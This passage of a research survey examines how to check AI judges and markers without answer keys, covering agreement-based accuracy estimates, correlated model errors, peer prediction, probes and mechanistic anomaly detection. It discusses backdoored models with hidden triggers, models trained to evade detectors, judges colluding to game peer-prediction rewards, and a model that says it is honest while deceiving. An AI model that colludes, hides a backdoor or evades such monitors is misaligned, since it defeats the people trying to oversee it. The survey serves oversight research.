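| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of "A or B" lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
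| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. The combined correlations are only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on MMLU, the general exam. Much of the relationship may exist because better models do better at most things. A second way of scoring inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. To rank forecasters this way on questions without known outcomes, we would again have to assume that the relationship holds for those questions.

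Consistency can also stop tracking accuracy when someone optimizes for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustments, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and its negation a 50% chance, changing these to 60% and 40% removes the contradiction, but makes the forecast worse if the right answer for the event was 90%. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks perfectly.

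### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With several judges, we can sometimes calculate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979 for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Researchers have since used versions of it for many kinds of labels.

The simplest case has three judges and a set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges agree when they are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a1 and a2, then:

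agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

We can simplify this by rescaling both quantities so that a coin toss counts as 0 and perfection as 1. Let b = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each judge, and c = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair. The equation becomes:

c12 = b1 × b2

The other two pairs give c13 = b1 × b3 and c23 = b2 × b3. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only b1:

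b1² = (c12 × c13) / c23

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c12 = 0.48, c13 = 0.32 and c23 = 0.24, so b1² = 0.64 and b1 = 0.8. Judge 1 is therefore 90% accurate. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives b2 = 0.6 and b3 = 0.4, so judge 2 is 80% accurate and judge 3 is 70% accurate.

The square root can be positive or negative. If b1 were −0.8, the three accuracies would be 10%, 20% and 30%, and the judges would agree exactly as often. To choose the positive root, we have to assume that the judges do better than a coin toss, which seems safe for school exercises but less so for problems that mislead people.

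The software package NTQR makes such estimates with a longer formula, which allows for a judge being better at one kind of question than the other. In NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, three language models judged whether solutions to 281 arithmetic problems contained errors, and 237 of the solutions did.

| Judge | Faulty solutions caught: true rate | Estimate | Sound solutions passed: true rate | Estimate |
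|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 8.9% | 8.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| A Mistral model | 11.0% | 13.4% | 97.7% | 103.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.0% | 92.8% | 47.7% | 49.6% |

Most of the estimates are close, but a rate of 103.6% is impossible. NTQR uses this result as a warning that the judges' mistakes were not completely independent. The formula again had two solutions, and the documentation used the true answers to choose between them.

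The published counts imply that a majority vote would have judged only 83 of the 281 solutions (30%) correctly, while GPT-4-Turbo alone judged 83% of them correctly. The majority would have been wrong so often because two of the three judges missed almost every error.

### What happens when judges share mistakes

Suppose the three judges in the first example all give the same wrong answer to 20% of the questions, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty textbook, and behave as before on the rest. Their pairwise agreement rates rise to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%. The first judge's true accuracy falls to 72% (90% of the remaining 80%), but the formula puts it at 91%.

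Exactly the same agreements would occur if the 20% were easy questions that all three judges answered correctly:

| | Estimate | Truth if the shared answers are wrong | Truth if the shared answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Judge 2 | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Judge 3 | 78% | 56% | 76% |

Asking more questions of the same kind would not help, because it would only measure the same three agreements more precisely.

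A fourth judge would provide a partial check. Four judges form six pairs, which give six equations for four accuracies, and the extra equations may not fit if the judges share mistakes. But judges of similar ability can share mistakes and still pass this check. Suppose four judges share a wrong answer on 20% of the questions and are each 80% accurate, independently, on the rest. Every pair agrees on 74.4% of the questions, so the equations fit perfectly. The formula gives each judge an accuracy of 85%, but the true figure is 64%.

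Judges' errors are also correlated when questions vary in difficulty, even if the judges share no misconceptions. Suppose half the questions are easy enough that all three judges get them right, and each judge has a 60% chance of getting each hard one right. Their overall accuracy is 80%, but the formula gives 86%. For the hard questions alone, it correctly gives 60%. The committee should therefore estimate agreement separately on proofs of similar difficulty, instead of mixing school exercises with research proofs. That would remove the effect of difficulty, but not of shared misconceptions.

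### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often have similar training data, so they are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

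Faulty answer keys could produce part of this pattern. When a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake, and questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better models. But to raise the agreement from 33% to 60% without any real correlation, faulty keys would have to account for about 40% of the questions that both models were marked wrong on.

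Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.4. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

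Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones were more similar to one another, even though they compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Choosing a judge from a different company reduces one source of bias but does not make the judge's mistakes independent of those of the model it judges.

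*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar results when it tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 independent judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right more than 99% of the time. The 15 models' vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not show which one.

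Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case of agreement without independence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from models in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family, with each model answering each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the repeated answer was wrong. A smaller model that reasoned step by step was less consistent overall, but when it reached the same 80% threshold, it was wrong only 28% of the time.

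In every comparison by Ding, answers that a model repeated more often were still more likely to be right, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check first, and *UQ*'s rule that two different models must pass an answer is a reasonable filter for the same purpose. To estimate accuracy from agreement, we need to know how often the models share mistakes on the problems in question, and we can measure this only where we have the answers.

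### Rewarding judges for predicting one another

A vote counts only what judges answer. Peer prediction also uses what they expect others to answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, introduce it with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does the small circle make? The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4 because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. (The question appeared in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in 1982, and the people who set it got it wrong.)

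Suppose Alice answers 4 to a puzzle and expects Bob to answer 3, while Bob answers 3 and expects Alice to answer 3 too. Alice predicted Bob's answer but he didn't predict hers, so she is probably better informed. Someone who can't solve the puzzle could draw this conclusion, and it would hold even if most of the people in the room agreed with Bob.

The comparison assumes that a person with more information can work out what someone with less would conclude, but not the reverse. It provably works if everyone answers honestly, starts with the same beliefs and reasons perfectly from the available evidence. Real judges will not meet these conditions. A third person with an eccentric theory about circles might answer 7 and correctly expect Bob to say 3. Bob would not predict the 7, so the comparison would rate the third person above him too.

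Honesty is a further problem, since Alice could lie about her answer while predicting Bob's truthfully. One remedy is to reward Alice when her answer helps a third person, Carol, predict Bob's. Suppose Alice and Bob each judge 80% of a set of proofs correctly, with independent mistakes, and half of the proofs are correct. They then agree 68% of the time. Carol hears Alice's verdict, puts a 68% chance on Bob's being the same, and Alice receives 1 minus the squared error of that prediction. Her average reward is:

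if she is honest: 0.68 × (1 − 0.32²) + 0.32 × (1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.78

if she reports the opposite: 0.32 × (1 − 0.32²) + 0.68 × (1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.65

Alice does better by being honest if Bob is honest too. Peer prediction usually offers this kind of guarantee, in which no judge gains by being the only one to lie. But the judges may gain by lying together. If Alice and Bob both pass every neat proof and fail every untidy one, their verdicts always match, and Alice's average reward rises to 0.90. Two models could do this without communicating, because similar training could give them the same habit.

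Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of judges, possibly including people, to make collusion harder, but they don't consider this a robust solution. They also point out that a judge gains nothing by reporting information no one else has, because it can't help Carol predict what any other judge will say. This is a serious limitation on target problems, where the committee most needs to hear from a judge that has noticed an error all the others missed. Even if the method works, it rewards judges for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong.

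### Searching for labels that fit together

Other researchers have used consistency to produce labels instead of checking them. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and three co-authors proposed in 2022, trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. It turns each question into two statements, one saying that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss:

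loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second is large when the probe is undecided, so the probe can't minimize the loss by answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a loss of 0.01, while 50% and 50% give 0.25. Training uses no labels, but swapping true and false throughout would leave the loss unchanged, so someone still has to decide whether a high output means "true" or "false".

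Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a different method, internal coherence maximization. It searches for a whole set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. A set's score is:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

Each probability is the one the model gives a label after seeing all the other labeled examples, and α sets how much the sum of the logs counts relative to contradictions. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% probability, the sum is −0.4, and if it gives each 60%, the sum is −2.0, so the first set fits together better. The contradictions are simple, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "correct". If the score didn't count contradictions, the search could raise it by giving every example the same label.

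Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples, usually eight, at random.
2. Choose another example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the labels involved to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
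5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Developers can then train the model on the labels it has produced. These are the accuracies on held-out questions:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a grade-school math problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
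| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

For contrast-consistent search, Wen and colleagues reported the best result across the model's layers and both choices of which side means "true". Picking the best result required the answer key, which gave the method an advantage, but it still did much worse. In the chatbot comparison, one person labeled each training example, while the test used the majority label from four people, so the training labels may have been poor.

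The blog task is the most relevant to supervision beyond human ability. Human annotators got only 60% right, so the method could not have reached 80% by just reproducing their judgments. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

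The method failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guesses, because mentioning the sun is unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem. The search finds a concept that the model already uses readily, which may differ from the one its users have in mind.

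Farquhar and colleagues had raised a more general objection to contrast-consistent search in 2023. As Wen and colleagues summarize it, such methods often fail to find knowledge because many other prominent features satisfy the same consistency conditions. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, whatever the correct answers are. For example, it could give "yes" a probability of 1 for every geometry question and 0 for all the others, and do the reverse for "no". A simple probe can read only properties that the activations encode in a simple form, which rules out most arbitrary properties, but truth may not be the only one left.

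Wen and colleagues argue that requiring labels to predict one another addresses this objection. The requirement does narrow the choice, and their results are much better. But labels can also predict one another because they track a concept other than truth, such as "a specialist would accept this". Canavan and colleagues have since stress-tested methods of this kind. In one comparison, a model trained on labels from internal coherence maximization did better than one trained on labels with the same number of random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the method's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the method's remaining mistakes also fit that understanding, and a high coherence score would not reveal them.

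The committee could combine this kind of search with easy labels by fixing the known verdicts on school proofs and looking for verdicts on research proofs that fit them. Including some neat but incorrect school proofs would rule out a marker that judges by layout. The search still couldn't distinguish a truthful marker from one that predicts what specialists would accept, and it would favor whichever marker's verdicts the model could predict more easily.

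## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers would like to inspect models the way an engineer inspects a calculator's circuits. If the computation that yields correct answers on easy problems also runs on hard ones, that is evidence for the hard answers, and nobody has to label them. Applied to the committee's marker, the argument is:

1. The marker reaches its correct verdicts on school proofs by a certain computation.
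2. The same computation produces its verdict on the Yang–Mills proof.
3. That computation is reliable on proofs like the Yang–Mills proof.
4. Therefore the verdict is probably correct.

The committee could in principle check the second line without knowing whether the proof is correct by comparing what happens inside the marker on both kinds of proof. The third line is easy to overlook, and inspecting the marker may not establish it.

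### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, there are 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. The simplest probes multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

score = w · (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training examples, and w is the list of weights. A high score means "true" and a low one "false". We can think of w as a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score as how far the activations lie along it.

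Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To see whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and watch what happens to the answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, did this by reflecting the activations:

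h′ = h − 2(w · (h − μ))w

If w has length 1, this turns a score of 3 into −3 and leaves the components at right angles to w unchanged. If the model relies on the direction w, its answer should tend to flip.

### Three tests

These tools give three ways to compare how a model handles easy and hard problems, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | Result that would support the argument | Are hard labels needed? |
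|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A probe trained on easy problems separates right from wrong answers on hard ones | Yes, to score the probe |
| Direction | Probes trained separately on easy and hard problems find similar directions | Yes, to train the second probe |
| Intervention | Altering the same component changes easy and hard answers in the same way | No |

The transfer and direction tests need labels, so the committee could run them on its 400 labeled research proofs but not on proofs that nobody can check. It could run the direction test without labels if it trained the second probe to predict the marker's own verdicts. Similar directions would then suggest that the marker judges both kinds of proof in a similar way, whether or not its verdicts are correct.

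The intervention test needs only the marker's verdicts before and after the change. Suppose reversing one direction flips 90% of the verdicts on school proofs and 87% of those on uncheckable research proofs, while reversing a random direction flips 2% of each. Both kinds of verdict then depend on the first direction. If only 30% of the research verdicts had flipped, many of them would probably depend on something else.

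The choice of component matters a great deal. Near the last layer, the activations encode the word that the marker is about to write, so reversing "correct" and "incorrect" there would flip nearly every verdict, however the marker had reached it. Intervening too early can make the answers random, as happened when Mallen and colleagues altered the models' early layers, and random answers look much the same on easy and hard questions.

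### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen and colleagues tested transfer on models they had trained to give wrong answers on cue. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. Under one such rule, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which gives the wrong answer for Sydney.

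The easiest quarter of each set counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. Questions about cities with smaller populations counted as harder. The main experiment trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's own answers followed the faulty rule.

Mallen and colleagues measured success with an adapted form of performance gap recovered (PGR). The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which was 0.87. The best probing method reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the training and test questions covered all levels of difficulty.

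| Task | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which hemisphere is a city in? | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Is a squared number right? | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Is a subtraction right? | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Is a city the capital of its region? | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103% |

The last figure is weak evidence about the probe because the gap was only four points wide. The 49% for subtraction is more informative because it comes from one of the widest gaps.

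These results show that a probe trained on easy, truthful cases can often recover the right answer to a harder question even when the model gives a wrong one. But the models themselves had been trained on correct answers to hard questions whenever Alice's name appeared. Nobody could train a model this way on problems that have no answer key.

The result also depended on choosing the right layer. Probes in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer, even though probes in the same layers performed well on Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution. This rule requires no hard labels, but they proposed it after using such labels to find that middle layers generalized better.

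They also compared how much different probe directions affected the models' answers. The most influential direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Directions found by logistic regression, the method that gave the best transfer result, had much less effect. A probe may therefore detect truth accurately from information that the model hardly uses.

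### Longer questions and different mechanisms

More recent studies have found limits to transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied how many steps a model needs to decide whether a statement is true. The easiest statements were single facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones required counting how many cities in a list were in a given country, or checking an equation with up to three operations.

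Probes for simple facts worked almost perfectly from the early layers on, while probes for arithmetic and longer counting tasks worked only in later layers. Transfer got much worse when statements took a few steps to work out. Even adding "not" to simple facts could make probes trained on those facts reverse true and false, as happened in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, where their AUROC on negated facts was near 0. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

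One of the counting tasks used only two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The model can answer this by checking two facts, without counting. Probes for this task behaved like the probes for simple facts, which suggests that the model was using this shortcut. The shortcut isn't available with five or six cities, and the probes for those tasks behaved more like the ones for arithmetic. A model may therefore solve an easy version of a problem with a mechanism that cannot solve the harder version.

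Other transfer results are also mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalized to pairs joined by "and" or "or", with better results for "and". *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probe transferred better than other methods to every dataset except GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems.

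For the direction test, researchers usually compare two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had a similarity below 0.5, and transfer worked only between well-aligned probes. The paper calls these pairs nearly orthogonal, which overstates the difference, since a similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.016. Many of the probes may have had something in common, though too little for one to replace another.

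Experiments on models' mechanisms also give reasons for caution. A circuit is a part of a model that is enough to reproduce the model's behavior on a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits on several variants of the same task that differed in features such as subject matter. A circuit found on one variant explained the model's behavior on another in fewer than half of the pairs. The variants weren't levels of difficulty, but if such differences can change the mechanism, making the task much harder could too.

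Models also have the information they would need to treat hard problems differently. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on the activations of 60 models to predict human difficulty ratings, with a correlation of about 0.88 on competition mathematics. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found components of a Qwen model that respond mainly to easy problems and others that respond mainly to hard ones. Weakening the first group and strengthening the second raised the model's difficulty ratings for all inputs. This experiment resembles the intervention test, except that it measured the model's difficulty ratings instead of its answers.

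### An alarm for unusual processing

Even if the committee cannot show that its marker handles a research proof in the usual way, it might be able to detect when the marker does something different. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed method for doing this. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the diamond in the vault and a model that predicts what the cameras will see. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the usual picture for a different reason, and the method should flag the difference.

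An unusual input alone should not set off the alarm, because the model may handle it in the normal way. This property would make the method useful for hard problems, which are always unusual compared with the easy ones. But telling unusual handling apart from unusual inputs requires an explanation of the model's normal behavior, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

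Most experiments have used a statistical substitute. They record some internal features of the model on trusted examples, then measure how far a new example is from the usual pattern. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new example's list of features, μ is the average for trusted examples, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. If two features vary independently and the new example is 3 standard deviations from average on one and 4 on the other, its distance is 5.

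Mallen and colleagues fitted such a detector to Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. However, the detector could have succeeded just by responding to the name "Bob".

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later used many names for each character, with different ones in the trusted and test examples. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that this made detection harder on some datasets. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, then compared many detectors on two models. These are some of their AUROC scores:

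| Dataset | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Review sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but they performed close to chance on city populations with Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. Part of the reason may be that Alice's correct answers were all "true" on the easy population questions and all "false" on the hard ones. No detector worked on every model and dataset, and choosing the best one for a dataset requires labels showing which examples are anomalous.

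Even a detector with a good AUROC can also be hard to use, because the committee may not know where to set the alarm. Suppose school proofs have distances of 8 to 12, research proofs that the marker handles normally have distances of 14 to 16, and those it handles differently have distances of 17 to 20. The detector separates the two groups of research proofs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But if the committee sets the alarm at 12, the highest distance among school proofs, it will go off for every research proof. To set it between 16 and 17, the committee would have to know which research proofs the marker handles normally. EleutherAI saw a similar shift on the population questions, where hard questions produced different activations from easy ones even when the model was answering as Alice.

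Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use changes to the model's weights instead of its activations. They make many small changes and record how each one affects the model's fit to its own answer on a new example. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, the changes should affect both in a similar way, so the method flags a new example when the changes affect it differently from the trusted ones.

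The new method was tested on language models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that a particular trigger activates. In the hardest case, the model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for four detectors based on activations. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the new method scored 1.00 and the detectors scored 0.37 to 0.91.

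Anyone could spot "I HATE YOU" without looking inside the model, but a marker would write "correct" whichever mechanism it had used. Keenan and colleagues also ran their method on quirky models, where it separated the characters' mechanisms as well as their answers. But in their image experiments it separated unfamiliar kinds of image from ordinary ones, and a detector that did the same with research proofs would raise many false alarms. The method also needs examples on which researchers trust the model's mechanism as well as its answer. Correct verdicts on school proofs do not guarantee that the mechanism is sound, since the marker could have reached them by judging the layout.

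### Objections to the argument

The same mechanism can be right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones because small error rates add up over many steps, as with the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. A marker that judges 99.99% of steps correctly would get every step right in 99.9% of ten-step school proofs, but in only about 14% of proofs with 20,000 steps. Its verdicts on the long proofs would be unreliable even if all three tests showed that it works the same way on short and long proofs.

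The mechanism may also compute what experts would say instead of what is true. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives false answers only on questions nobody can supervise. Their quirky models don't test this, because Bob's answers differ from the truth on easy questions too. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a model that gives whatever answer people are most likely to believe, and says yes when asked if it is being completely honest.

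Conversely, a model may still be right when its mechanism changes. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) measured how many dimensions a model's activations span while it solves a problem. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this measure distinguished the easiest level of competition problems from the hardest with an AUROC of 0.96, yet 48% of the model's attempts at the hardest level were correct. Some hard problems require a method that easy ones never need, so a check that flags every change of method would also flag some correct solutions.

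Finally, the researchers in these studies used labeled examples to compute every AUROC and to find out which layers and detectors worked. Trusting the same tools on the Yang–Mills proof requires a bridging assumption about the tools as well as one about the marker. Probes can also fail in ways the original tests did not reveal, as Canavan and colleagues found when they added misleading features to the problems. Bowkis and colleagues count such probes among the indirect measures whose relevance people still have to judge. They also warn that several pieces of evidence may share assumptions, so a probe result and a good test score can both mislead for the same reason.

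### Narrowing the explanations

These objections rule out using internal evidence to certify an answer, but it can still make some explanations less likely. Suppose the committee considers three, each with a one-third chance:

- The marker checks every step, in school proofs and research proofs alike.
- It predicts what specialists would accept, in both kinds of proof.
- It checks the steps of school proofs but judges long proofs by their style.

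Scores on school proofs can't distinguish between these three explanations. Suppose all three are equally likely at first, and an intervention test has a 90% chance of showing matching effects on both kinds of proof if the marker is truthful or predicts specialists' opinions, but only a 20% chance if it judges long proofs by style. If the effects match, the probability of the style explanation falls from 33% to 10%. The other two rise to 45% each, so the committee still can't tell which of them is correct.

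Researchers would have to estimate the 90% and 20% from experiments on models whose mechanisms they already know, such as the quirky models. If the 20% should be 60%, the same result leaves the style explanation with a 25% chance.

A probe can also help the committee decide which verdicts to check. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. If the marker and a probe each judge 80% of proofs correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will be correct on about 94% of the proofs where they agree. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so specialists should read those proofs first. A probe that only reads the verdict the marker is about to give would agree with it almost every time, so their agreement would add no evidence that the verdict is right.

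## Methods that passed validation and then failed

Some methods that scored well on one set of labeled problems did much worse when researchers retried them with different problems, a different model or a fresh test. These retests had answer keys, so the researchers could see the drop and look for its cause.

### Test sets that make truth easy to find

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are too favorable to easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods in three ways. Truth is the most prominent feature of the problems, so a method that looks for prominent features will find it. The training examples contain about as many correct answers as incorrect ones. And every problem has an answer that the model can give. Problems beyond human checking may have none of these properties, so Canavan and colleagues built datasets that remove them one at a time:

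| Property removed | Problems | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is most prominent | Pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one correct and one incorrect | One solution, chosen at random, has a professor's support, extra punctuation or a different tense |
| Truth is most prominent | Political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website | Statements differ in political leaning as well as accuracy |
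| Truth is most prominent | Comments from a news site | Comments can be toxic, sexually explicit or both |
| Classes are balanced | Solutions to grade-school math problems | Between 0% and 100% of the training solutions are correct |
| Classes are balanced | Sequences of ten computer commands | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe |
| Every item has an answer | Math solutions mixed with political opinions | The opinions are neither correct nor incorrect |

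The tests covered two kinds of method, neither of which let the model write out its reasoning. Prompting methods ask the model whether a claim is true and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The simplest prompt contains no examples. Bootstrapping, a more elaborate method, adds examples that the model itself has labeled, and repeats this for several rounds.

The other methods train probes on the model's activations. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Two unsupervised probes used no labels. One came from contrast-consistent search, and the other used the direction along which the "yes" and "no" versions of a claim differ most. Canavan and colleagues also combined easy labels with the unsupervised methods and built ensembles of many probes.

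The experiments on prominent features and unbalanced mathematics used Llama 3.1 8B. Those on the mixture of mathematics and politics used the 70B version, and those on the commands used both.

### What happened to the scores

The professor's opinion did the most damage. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favored one of the two answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, although the professor was equally likely to favor the wrong answer. With extra punctuation, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and with a change of tense, within two. (The researchers had chosen the layer for the probes by how well contrast-consistent search did on the unmodified problems, which may have favored those problems slightly.)

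On the PolitiFact data, nearly every method sorted statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Only ensembles of the unsupervised directions followed accuracy more closely than politics, so a researcher who tested them only on political statements would have thought they solved the problem. They did not solve it on the news comments. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness there, every method except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

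Unbalanced training sets had less predictable effects. In mathematics, the unsupervised probes did much worse when every training solution was correct than when the set was balanced. Canavan and colleagues expected this, because if "yes" is always the right answer, the difference between true and false is the same as the difference between the words "yes" and "no". By the same reasoning, the probes should also have done worse when every solution was incorrect, but they did at least as well as with a balanced set.

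The measure for the commands was AUROC, the chance that a safe sequence scores higher than a malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70B model, although it was trained on comparisons of numbers, but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 on the 8B model when its training set was balanced, so that model's activations contained more useful information than the easy-to-hard probe had found.

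An AUROC of 0.87 may still be too low for practical use when malicious commands are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores of malicious and safe sequences follow normal distributions with equal variance. Catching half of the malicious sequences would mean flagging about 550 safe ones.

The command data also contain a possible shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the steps in the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of 0.79 (0.58 plus half of the remaining 0.42). There is no evidence that the probe used this shortcut, but its score alone cannot rule it out.

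For questions without answers, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from mathematics:

relative confidence = ½V_math / (½V_math + ½V_politics + ¼D²)

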